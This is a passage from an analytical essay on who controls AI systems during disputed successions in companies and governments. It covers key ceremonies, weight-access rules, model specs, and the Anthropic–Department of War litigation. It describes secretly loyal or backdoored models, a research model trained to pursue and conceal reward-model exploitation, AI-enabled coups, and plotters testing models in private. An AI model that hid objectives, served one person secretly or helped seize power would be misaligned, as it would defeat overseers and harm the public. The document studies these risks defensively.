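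Staff and outside volunteers use the root key at formal ceremonies, usually four times a year, at one of two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers called cryptographic officers, and at least three must take part to unlock the hardware that holds the key. Another seven people hold cards for recovering the key after a disaster, which takes five of them. At each ceremony, the root key signs a set of working keys that last three months, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains.

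This arrangement gives the internet time to cope with a missing key holder, because the working keys function until they expire even if the officers can't meet. An AI company could likewise approve routine operation for a limited period, such as three months, so that a chief executive's death wouldn't shut down customers' services. The approval shouldn't cover new training runs or copies of the weights, because the company would then keep carrying out the dead executive's plans until the approval expired.

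The ceremonies also show the problem with assuming that officers' absences are independent. If each of seven officers had an independent 10% chance of being absent, at least three would be available 99.98% of the time. But absences can share a cause, as when the COVID-19 pandemic kept people from traveling. ICANN says it temporarily had to allow only remote attendance. It kept the system running by adapting its procedures, which is harder to do safely when people disagree about who is in charge.

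IANA replaces its volunteers one or two at a time. Its list of ceremonies shows one officer leaving the eastern site in October 2024, two leaving the western site in February 2025 and another leaving the eastern site in November 2025. When two recovery holders left in April 2024, the agenda also included reissuing the recovery cards, much as Shamir's method would require. Because IANA replaces holders gradually, most of those at any ceremony have done it before. Gradual replacement is also much easier than replacing everyone after a takeover.

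### Replacing the key itself

ICANN has replaced the root key twice. It planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because some resolvers didn't seem ready. The switch on October 11, 2018, had little effect on users, according to SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). The pandemic delayed the second replacement, and then a change of security hardware forced ICANN to create another new key.

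| Date | Step in the second replacement |
|---|---|
| April 26, 2024 | Officers generate the new key |
| July 24, 2024 | IANA publishes its details so that software makers can distribute them |
| January 11, 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone, but the old one keeps signing |
| February 10, 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should start to trust the new key |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
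| January 11, 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| April 29, 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

The long wait before the switch gave resolvers time to adopt the new key and gave ICANN a spare. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) explains that ICANN could have switched to it early in an emergency. ICANN reported before the switch that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data had adopted the new key. If ICANN had revoked the old key before those resolvers adopted the new one, they would have had no key they could trust.

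The change took place at 14:00 UTC on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the replacement had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN isn't due to revoke the old key until January, so it has time to investigate before the last step that would be hard to undo.

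For almost two years, resolvers will have trusted both keys. This is safe because ICANN controls both, so nobody can use one against the other. If a dismissed chief executive had the old key and the board had the new one, two years of overlap would be dangerous. The root key replacement is therefore a good model for ordering and testing the steps, but not for how long each should take in a dispute.

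ICANN also gives outsiders ways to check its work. It publishes the agenda of each ceremony, and in 2024 it announced that an accounting firm had completed the fourteenth consecutive annual audit of its key management without finding exceptions (failures to follow the required controls) (ICANN (2024)). The agendas for April and August 2026 included destroying old hardware. This is as close as an organization can get to proving that it no longer has a key, because it can prove that the key is gone from its own machines but can't prove that nobody secretly took a copy.

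### What AI developers have disclosed

AI companies have published less about their arrangements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures required two people to authorize access to the model's weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives staff more time to notice someone copying them. OpenAI had said in June 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, required approval from more than one party.

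A two-person rule makes it harder for one engineer to steal a model. It is less useful against a chief executive or a deputy with loyal subordinates, who may easily find a second person. Anthropic's security standard at the time also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it was meant to stop, and senior insiders are the people most likely to contest a succession.

Neither announcement explained who could change the list of approvers. If the chief executive can change it alone, the person the rule most needs to restrain can choose the approvers. If only the board can change it, somebody in the company still has to enter the new names into the access system, and during a dispute both claimants would try to reach that administrator first. One remedy, suggested by ICANN's reliance on outside volunteers, is to require at least one approver who doesn't work for the company and whom neither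 claimant can dismiss.

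## Whom an AI system should obey during a disputed transfer

Someone who has the weights, the keys and the data centers still needs the AI system to carry out her orders. Until now, rulers and plotters have depended on people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse, as Soviet commanders apparently did in 1991 and OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Whether an AI system doing the same jobs would refuse depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

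### What changes when AI replaces the staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time. The gap has since narrowed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

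An institution's leaders could openly have AI workers trained to obey them personally, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would slow the work. In another, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict.

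A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. A secretly loyal system would pursue that person's or group's interests flexibly, whereas a backdoor produces preset behavior on a few rare inputs. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to introduce a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, an executive could have them do this work. Each generation of models could then build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached models that armies and ministries use.

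Exclusive access means that a few people have AI far more capable than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that thinks at human speed. They divide the company's likely computing power, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. They also cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A regulator four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

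Each of these dangers makes the others worse. An executive whose AI workers openly obey him can order them to hide loyalties in the next model. If he also has the strongest AI, outside auditors will have trouble finding those loyalties. A secretly loyal model could also do its best work for one person and give everybody else bad advice.

Davidson and colleagues expect pressure, especially in government and the military, for AI systems that follow the law, and they don't expect systems to obey leaders blindly by default. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could be a bigger obstacle to plotters than an army, because if they can't retrain the model, they won't find a copy more willing to obey.

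### Which findings about coups carry over

Coups depend heavily on what people expect one another to do, which assumes that they make separate decisions. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the officers are replaced by 20 copies of one model that all respond alike, and that model has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that it stays secret rises to 90%. With three independently developed models, each with the same 10% chance of reporting, the chance of secrecy is 73%. This gives some support to Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, though it also suggests that a few suppliers offer much less protection than many people do.

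A plotter can also test beforehand whether a model would join a coup. An officer who asks colleagues that question takes a serious risk, but someone with a private copy of the weights can ask the model a thousand times without anyone finding out. The plotter could then partly measure p, the chance of success in the earlier formula for a plotter's choice.

The table applies this reasoning to other findings about states and companies. No organization has yet gone through a disputed succession after replacing most of its staff with AI, so the last column is inference.

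| Finding | What it depends on | If AI does the staff's work |
|---|---|---|
| People back the side they expect to win | Many separate decisions | Weaker inside the organization, but still true of suppliers, competitors and governments |
| Supporters desert a leader they expect to die | Supporters who want future rewards | True of the remaining executives, but not of the AI |
| Naming an heir can create a rival | An heir with a motive and allies | Stronger, because access can replace allies |
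| A clear succession rule makes handovers safer | People who can tell whom the rule names | True only if the system follows the rule and can check who satisfies it |
| Offices restrain a leader | Office-holders with followers of their own | Fails if the office-holders' AI workers answer to the leader |
| Autocoups succeed more often than coups | An incumbent who already commands the staff | Stronger, because fewer people can refuse |
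| Staff can reverse a dismissal by threatening to leave | Staff the company can't replace | Fails |

When AI systems replace workers, findings about why people want power still apply better than findings about what stops them from taking it. A deputy who is passed over for the top job has the same motive whether people or AI systems do the company's work. But most of the restraints on her are other people, and automation removes some of those people.

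Partial automation would leave a few people with a great deal of influence. If a company needs only the 30 engineers who run its access systems, a claimant has to win over 30 people instead of several thousand. But those 30 could also agree among themselves more easily, so they might be a better check than you would expect from so few people, at least until their jobs are automated too.

### What developers tell their models about authority

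*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its intentions for Claude. The document gives Claude three kinds of principal, meaning those whose instructions Claude should take into account. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) list them as Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude normally trusts them in that order, though the ranking isn't strict.

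In the text that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when principals disagree about safety. They give this reason: current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude. They don't claim that Anthropic is wiser than anyone else. They add that Claude should by default be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

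The constitution also addresses the loss of human refusal as a check on illegitimate seizures of power. Such seizures have needed many people to cooperate, so Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold the person accountable, and whether the person is acting openly.

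If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its chain of authority, for instance by stealing its weights or training it without authorization, it should stop helping and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive or sabotage anyone, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. A thief can therefore still retrain the model. Anthropic accepts that risk because it doesn't want a model that fights its overseers whenever it concludes they are illegitimate.

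OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in what the company calls a chain of command. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed five levels of authority:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation |
| Developer | Businesses and programmers who build on the model |
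| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |

Text that the model reads on a web page or receives from another program has no authority by default. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. When two root-level principles conflict, it should do nothing.

OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any evidence that somebody has compromised oversight. Another rule tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This rule would be useful in a disputed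 succession, because a plotter might describe an order to copy the weights as a drill.

Both companies rank institutions and roles, not the people who fill them, so two rival boards of OpenAI would each claim to speak for OpenAI, and two rival boards of Anthropic would each claim to be its official process. If both OpenAI boards could send system messages, OpenAI's rule that later instructions override earlier ones would favor whichever board wrote last. The rule makes sense for the case OpenAI designed it for, which is people changing their minds during a conversation.

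A winning claimant can also rewrite the rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product over which Anthropic keeps ultimate authority. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says the first question to ask about any constitution is how and when its authors will amend it. The answer determines how far anyone can rely on the present text in a succession, because a new chief executive who controlled training could delete the passage telling Claude to refuse him.

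The rules don't reliably determine behavior either. In OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec, later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. Those models are no longer the newest, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI still wrote in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The compliance scores cover many kinds of ordinary behavior, so they give little idea of how a model would respond to two boards. Anthropic also says that its constitution is for mainline, general-access models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A successor or a government might be taking over one of those specialized models.

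### Two boards

Suppose the founder of an AI company dies holding shares that carry most of the votes. Her daughter, as executor, votes those shares to replace the board. The old directors reply that a later will names a different executor, so the vote was void and they are still in office. Each board has a lawyer who supports its claim. The old board wants the current training run to continue, but the new board wants to stop it and copy the weights to a data center it trusts. The model also schedules appointments for several hundred hospitals.

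The Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery decide which directors are lawfully in office, but a decision would probably take weeks at least. The company could have trained the model and set up its access systems to follow any of four rules until the court decides.

| Rule | What happens on Monday | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the last authenticated authority | The old board stays in control and the training run continues | Incumbents who dispute a lawful dismissal, or a thief who obtains credentials before the dispute |
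| Continue routine work only | Hospitals keep their service, and training and copying stop | Whoever decides what counts as routine, or can split a forbidden task into ordinary-looking steps |
| Stop | Everything stops, including the hospital service | Anyone who can start a dispute |
| Wait for a court or a quorum | Nothing changes hands until a judge or enough key holders decide | Whoever gains from delay, or can influence the judge or keep key holders away |

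If the system obeys the last authenticated authority, nobody has to judge the will. The system checks a digital signature against the list it had before the dispute. But if the daughter is right, people with no right to the company will control it for weeks. They could use that time to retrain the model so that it never accepts the new board. Incumbents already have the advantage in an autocoup, so a rule that automatically favors them is dangerous.

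Stopping the model during a dispute gives a lot of power to people who have no claim to the company, even though it looks neutral. A competitor could finance a hopeless lawsuit to shut down the model. Either board could threaten to keep the dispute going until the hospitals begged the other board to give in. The problem would be worse if a convincing message about a dispute were enough to stop the model. Suppose forgers send it 10,000 fake notices a year and one in 1,000 is convincing. The model would then stop ten times a year for no reason. If a real dispute happens once in ten years, there would be 100 false stops for every justified one.

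Anthropic's rule that a compromised Claude should become passive comes closest to telling the system to stop, but it requires strong evidence of compromise, which should prevent most of these false alarms. The rule is meant for theft and unauthorized training, where any help benefits someone with no right to it. It is less suited to the dispute between the two boards, because one board is lawful and the hospitals have done nothing wrong.

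Limiting the system to routine work resembles the order Delaware judges often give in these cases, which bars whoever is running the company from doing anything out of the ordinary until the ruling. A judge can punish a director who stretches the meaning of "ordinary", but an AI system may not notice the stretching because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it usually knows less about its situation than a person would and is easier to fool. The company should therefore write a list of forbidden actions before any dispute, and the list should include at least training, copying the weights, changing who can approve access and deleting logs. The access system should enforce the list, so that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

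Waiting for a court ruling settles who wins, but the company needs another rule for what the system does until then. The system also needs a way to recognize a genuine ruling, since a forger can fake a court order as easily as a letter from the board. One solution is for neutral key holders to confirm the ruling with their own signatures. When the dispute is over who governs a country, the courts may be part of it. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, but they don't claim to have a general answer.

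The best arrangement for this company probably combines several approaches. Any three of five neutral key holders can declare a dispute. Routine services then continue for up to three months under the instructions already in force, while the access system blocks everything on the forbidden list. The freeze ends when a court has ruled and the key holders have confirmed the ruling. Letting one person stop the whole system makes sense in ordinary times, but during a dispute either board could use that power as a threat, so it should pass to the key holders.

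This arrangement still favors the old board, which keeps its offices and the company's income while it waits, and so has little reason to hurry. It also helps competitors, because the training run is frozen, and in a close race three months could lose the company its lead. That risk might push the boards to settle, or it might persuade a future board to abolish the freeze before anyone needs it. Each board would also receive the model's reports of compromised oversight concerning the other board, unless the company gives the model an independent recipient for them.

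### What a successor should check before accepting a model

Even if the court rules for the new board and the board checks the weights' cryptographic fingerprint, it still needs to know whom the previous leaders trained the model to obey and whether they did so openly.

The board should begin with the records, including the training data, the code, the instructions given to the people or AI systems that graded the model's answers, and the logs of who changed them. It should also find out which earlier models helped build this one, because a secret loyalty could have come from any of them. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a report on how outsiders can tell whether a model follows its published rules, distinguishes behavioral evidence, which comes from observing the model, from process evidence, which concerns what its developers did. It finds significant gaps in the public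 evidence of both kinds. A successor inside the company can obtain far more process evidence than the public can, if the previous leaders kept honest records.

The weights may not account for all of the model's behavior. Developers can add hidden instructions to each conversation or attach small components that change how the model responds. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained such components on material based on Claude's constitution and added them to small models from other developers. In one model, the components raised the rate of resisting manipulation over several turns of conversation by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. Whoever runs the model can turn the effect up or down without retraining. A departing executive could remove such a component without changing the weights, leaving the successor with the right model but weaker safeguards.

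The board should then test the model itself. It could make the same sensitive request in the name of the old chief executive, the new one and a stranger, and compare the answers. It shouldn't rely on the company's other models to run or grade these tests, since they may share the model's loyalty. Keeping a version from before the dispute would give auditors something to compare the model with, and a fallback if the model fails.

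### Searching for hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a secret in a model and tested whether auditors could find it. They trained the model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the graders. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

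Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing answers and applying sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

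The result is encouraging for a successor who gets full access to the system, but discouraging for one who can only log in and use it. Only one team had the more limited access, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The auditors also had an easier job than a successor would, because they had reason to expect that there was something to find and nobody had falsified the records to mislead them. Their target may also have been easier to detect, since pleasing graders affects a model's answers on all kinds of topics, whereas loyalty to one person might affect them only when that person's power was at stake.

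In later work, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models don't reveal these behaviors when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools and did best with tools that use other models to generate many varied prompts. Some methods that performed well on their own didn't help the agent much. Models trained on examples of a behavior were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it.

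An executive who wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose the method hardest to detect. Screening the training data helps but can't rule out a loyalty, because data that looks harmless piece by piece can still change how a model behaves. Davidson and colleagues add that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or less access to its models and data than they need.

One recommendation is that companies prevent secret loyalties as well as look for them. AI systems that do research should refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models, and security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from inserting them. Prevention has to start early, because once secretly loyal models have built their own successors, a new board may have no version that is both free of the loyalty and recent enough to be useful.

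### The danger of precautions against coups

A chief executive who reads about these risks could decide to surround the system with people she trusts. She might replace the key holders with friends, dismiss a director who asks too many questions, and have the model trained to report "disloyal" staff to her, believing that she is preventing a coup. Siaka Stevens took similar steps after the failed coup in Sierra Leone.

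The objection applies to *AI-Enabled Coups* itself, because a vivid description of the danger gives every incumbent an excuse. Davidson and colleagues recognize that someone might seize power because they believe there would otherwise be a global catastrophe. In one of their scenarios, the head of a national AI project makes its systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears what the Pentagon will do with them.

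One reply is that a precaution against coups should also restrict the person proposing it. Suppose the chief executive wants to require two outsiders to approve any copying of the weights. The rule is probably a real precaution if it covers her too, but it is a step toward an autocoup if it exempts only her. Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument using a veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Even a powerful leader has reason to want protection against coups if she doesn't know who will run the system next.

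This works better for leaders who expect to lose power someday. A founder who expects to keep control for life already has a good idea of which position she will be in. Someone also has to pick the first key holders and auditors, and a clever incumbent can choose people who only look independent. It helps if different institutions choose them, none picks a majority, and their terms end at different times.

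Another reply is to spread the capabilities more widely. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful AI with several independent groups so that no small group has it alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate a country, but it does nothing to stop a single person from taking control inside a company. Sharing also adds risk, because each new group with access to advanced hacking or weapons design capabilities could misuse them or have them stolen.

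The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust vague emergency powers, but a weaker reason to do nothing. An incumbent who installs her own allies can justify it by citing efficiency or secrecy, without any theory of coups. Written rules at least let other people check what she has changed. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They have more confidence in safeguards that one person can't remove alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.

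## Transfers between companies and governments, and between governments

A government can restrain the head of an AI company, but it can also take over the company's systems and use them itself. Succession crises could then arise when the government's own leaders lose elections, fall ill or die. Several governments might instead give control to a joint body, but they would have to agree on who runs it.

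### What the US government could do to a company

| Power | What the government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buy the use of a model on agreed terms | The company can refuse the terms |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a company's products out of sensitive government systems | This punishes the company but doesn't give the government its model |
| Defense Production Act | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' | It may not reach a model's behavior or terms of use |
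| Emergency economic powers | Block deals in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Regulation | Require tests, reports or approval before release | Agencies need authority from Congress |
| Nationalization | Take ownership | This needs authority from Congress and fair compensation |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The president can use it to make companies accept defense orders and fill them first, and to direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go. A president could probably use it to get computing power ahead of other customers. The original act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

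The act probably doesn't let a president dictate how a model behaves. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can ordinarily reject a priority order if the customer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide, unless the department directs otherwise. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of its usual terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it doesn't supply. Courts don't appear to have ruled on either argument. The criminal penalty for defying an order is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so a company might well refuse and fight the order in court.

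A president who simply seized a company would have a weaker legal case. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the owners got their mills back. A court could return an AI company to its owners just as quickly, but if officials had copied the weights in the meantime, the owners would no longer have sole control of the model.

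### The Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, tried to make Anthropic change its terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. That fall it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible.

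On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it.

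| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a supply chain risk |
| March | The district court in California temporarily blocks the orders |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
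| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The courts reached different results partly because Hegseth had used two laws. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

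The appeals court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which is met if a supplier may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not open enforcement of a contract. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

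The department's supporters also have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If an elected government can't rely on its own equipment in a war, a private company has some control over the army.

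Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on the department's systems. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The military and its contractors therefore had much more control over the model than an ordinary business customer would. But their copy was fixed, and Anthropic controlled the training of every later version. The appeals court majority relied on this, writing that the department couldn't use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber". When models improve quickly, a government that takes the weights but not the people and computers that produce the next model will soon fall behind.

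A government may not need to take the weights if it can punish companies that refuse its terms. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Anthropic's request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is arguing its own case, but Henderson's warning is hard to answer if the majority's reading stands.

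The designation remained in force throughout the case because the appeals court refused to suspend it in April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

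Both sides were also negotiating terms for successors they couldn't choose. A contract that allows all lawful uses passes to the next president, whose lawyers may take a broader view of what is lawful. If Anthropic keeps its two restrictions, its next chief executive can drop them or add others. Each side might bargain differently if it imagined the other under worse leadership.

### When the president changes

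Three sets of rules cover most of what happens when an American president leaves office or can't serve. They predate the government's use of AI agents, and they work better for settling who is president than for giving that person control of a running system.

Under the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, the government gives the incoming president's team offices and money. Agencies must prepare briefings and plan who will temporarily fill senior posts. The president-elect receives a classified summary of threats, major military and covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. In 2020 Joe Biden's team didn't get most of this help until an official released it on November 23. Congress changed the rule in 2022. If the losing candidate hasn't conceded within five days, both teams now generally get help until the result is clear.

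The act doesn't specifically require a list of the government's AI systems, their standing instructions or the people who can retrain them. A new president could learn about every covert operation without finding out that somebody had retrained the intelligence agencies' main model in December. The act also doesn't restrict what the outgoing president does with these systems before leaving. After the 2028 election, the outgoing president will have 74 days left in office. At the pace Davidson thinks possible once AI does the research, nearly two years of AI progress could happen in that time.

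The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 makes it harder to dispute who won. Each state must certify its electors by a fixed date, and federal courts hear challenges quickly. An objection in Congress now needs support from a fifth of each house instead of one member of each, and the vice president has no power to decide which votes count. An AI system or the software controlling access to it could use the result of the count on January 6 to identify the next president.

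Someone still has to give the system an authentic notice of that result. If the outgoing president's staff maintain the list of authorized users, they could leave the old names on it. Congress could reduce this risk by having its own officers sign the notice too, and by requiring the access system to switch users automatically when the term ends at noon on January 20. Congress could also forbid retraining or copying military models after the election unless both teams agree, with an exception for urgent security repairs. This exception would have to be defined narrowly, because an outgoing president could describe almost any change as urgent.

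Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president becomes president at once if the president dies or resigns. A president who expects to be unconscious during an operation can hand over power temporarily by letter. If the president can't or won't do that, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to serve, and the vice president immediately becomes acting president.

The dangerous case is when a president whose powers have passed to the vice president says he is well. He can write to Congress to take them back, but the vice president and cabinet then have four days to object. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to two days to assemble if it isn't in session. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses agree that the president is unable to serve. For up to 27 days, both could be giving orders as the country's rightful leader.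 On the usual reading of the amendment, the vice president is lawfully in charge during that time, but an AI system trained to obey the president by name might still obey him.

The process also depends on the cabinet's ability to talk privately. A president whose AI system monitored official messages could learn of the discussion early and dismiss members before they had a majority. A president who controlled the cabinet's communications could also cut members off from one another, much as the Soviet plotters cut off Gorbachev. If there is no vice president, or the vice president is also incapacitated, nobody can start the process.

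### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that he had not said what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organizations, AI companies and others.

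News reports differ on who leads Trump's AI task force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as leader and lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while The News International reports that four people are in charge.

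A presidential task force ordinarily has only the authority that the president can lawfully delegate to it, and the next president can abolish it. This one could coordinate agencies without controlling any model. But suppose it came to direct the government's AI systems, and a dispute arose over Trump's health. Two of its members would have a say in the dispute: Vance would have to agree before Trump could be declared unable to serve, and Bessent would have a vote. They might then be deciding who was president while helping to direct the systems that both claimants wanted to use.

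### Whether an incumbent is the likeliest person to seize control

A head of government is probably in the best position to seize power with AI. A US president already commands the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and officials are used to obeying presidential orders, particularly in an emergency. Declaring a national emergency gives the president further legal powers, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end the emergency over a veto. Anyone else would have to build a rival organization or win over the existing one. An ambitious company executive, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might therefore find it easier to manipulate the president than to overthrow him.

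An incumbent can also take steps that look legal, and he relies more on his opponents' hesitation than on their help. This is consistent with the high success rate of autocoups. In China, where the top leader faces fewer independent checks, replacing officials with obedient AI systems might be enough.

One objection is that leaders of stable democracies almost always leave office when they lose elections. In Przeworski's data, none of the 18 democratic periods with more than six changes of the party in power broke down. This is evidence for the objection, but the sample is small. Even if the 18 periods were independent, the record would be compatible with a breakdown rate of up to about 15%. Because they shared much of the same history and technology, they provide less evidence than 18 independent cases would.

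Elected leaders may try to seize power even in rich, established democracies. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late one evening in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and legislators climbed the fences and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law within about three hours. Yoon gave way before morning. The resistance was strong, but it depended on people who could refuse to obey. If Yoon had sent drones run by an AI system trained to obey him, the legislators might not have reached the chamber.

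The objection is a good reason to think that any particular president is unlikely to attempt this, but a weaker reason to think that someone else is better placed to succeed. Davidson and colleagues consider a company executive the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty, but the incumbent could still have the advantage once AI systems are running the army. The most dangerous combination may be an executive who can alter the models and a president who can order their use.

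### National and international projects

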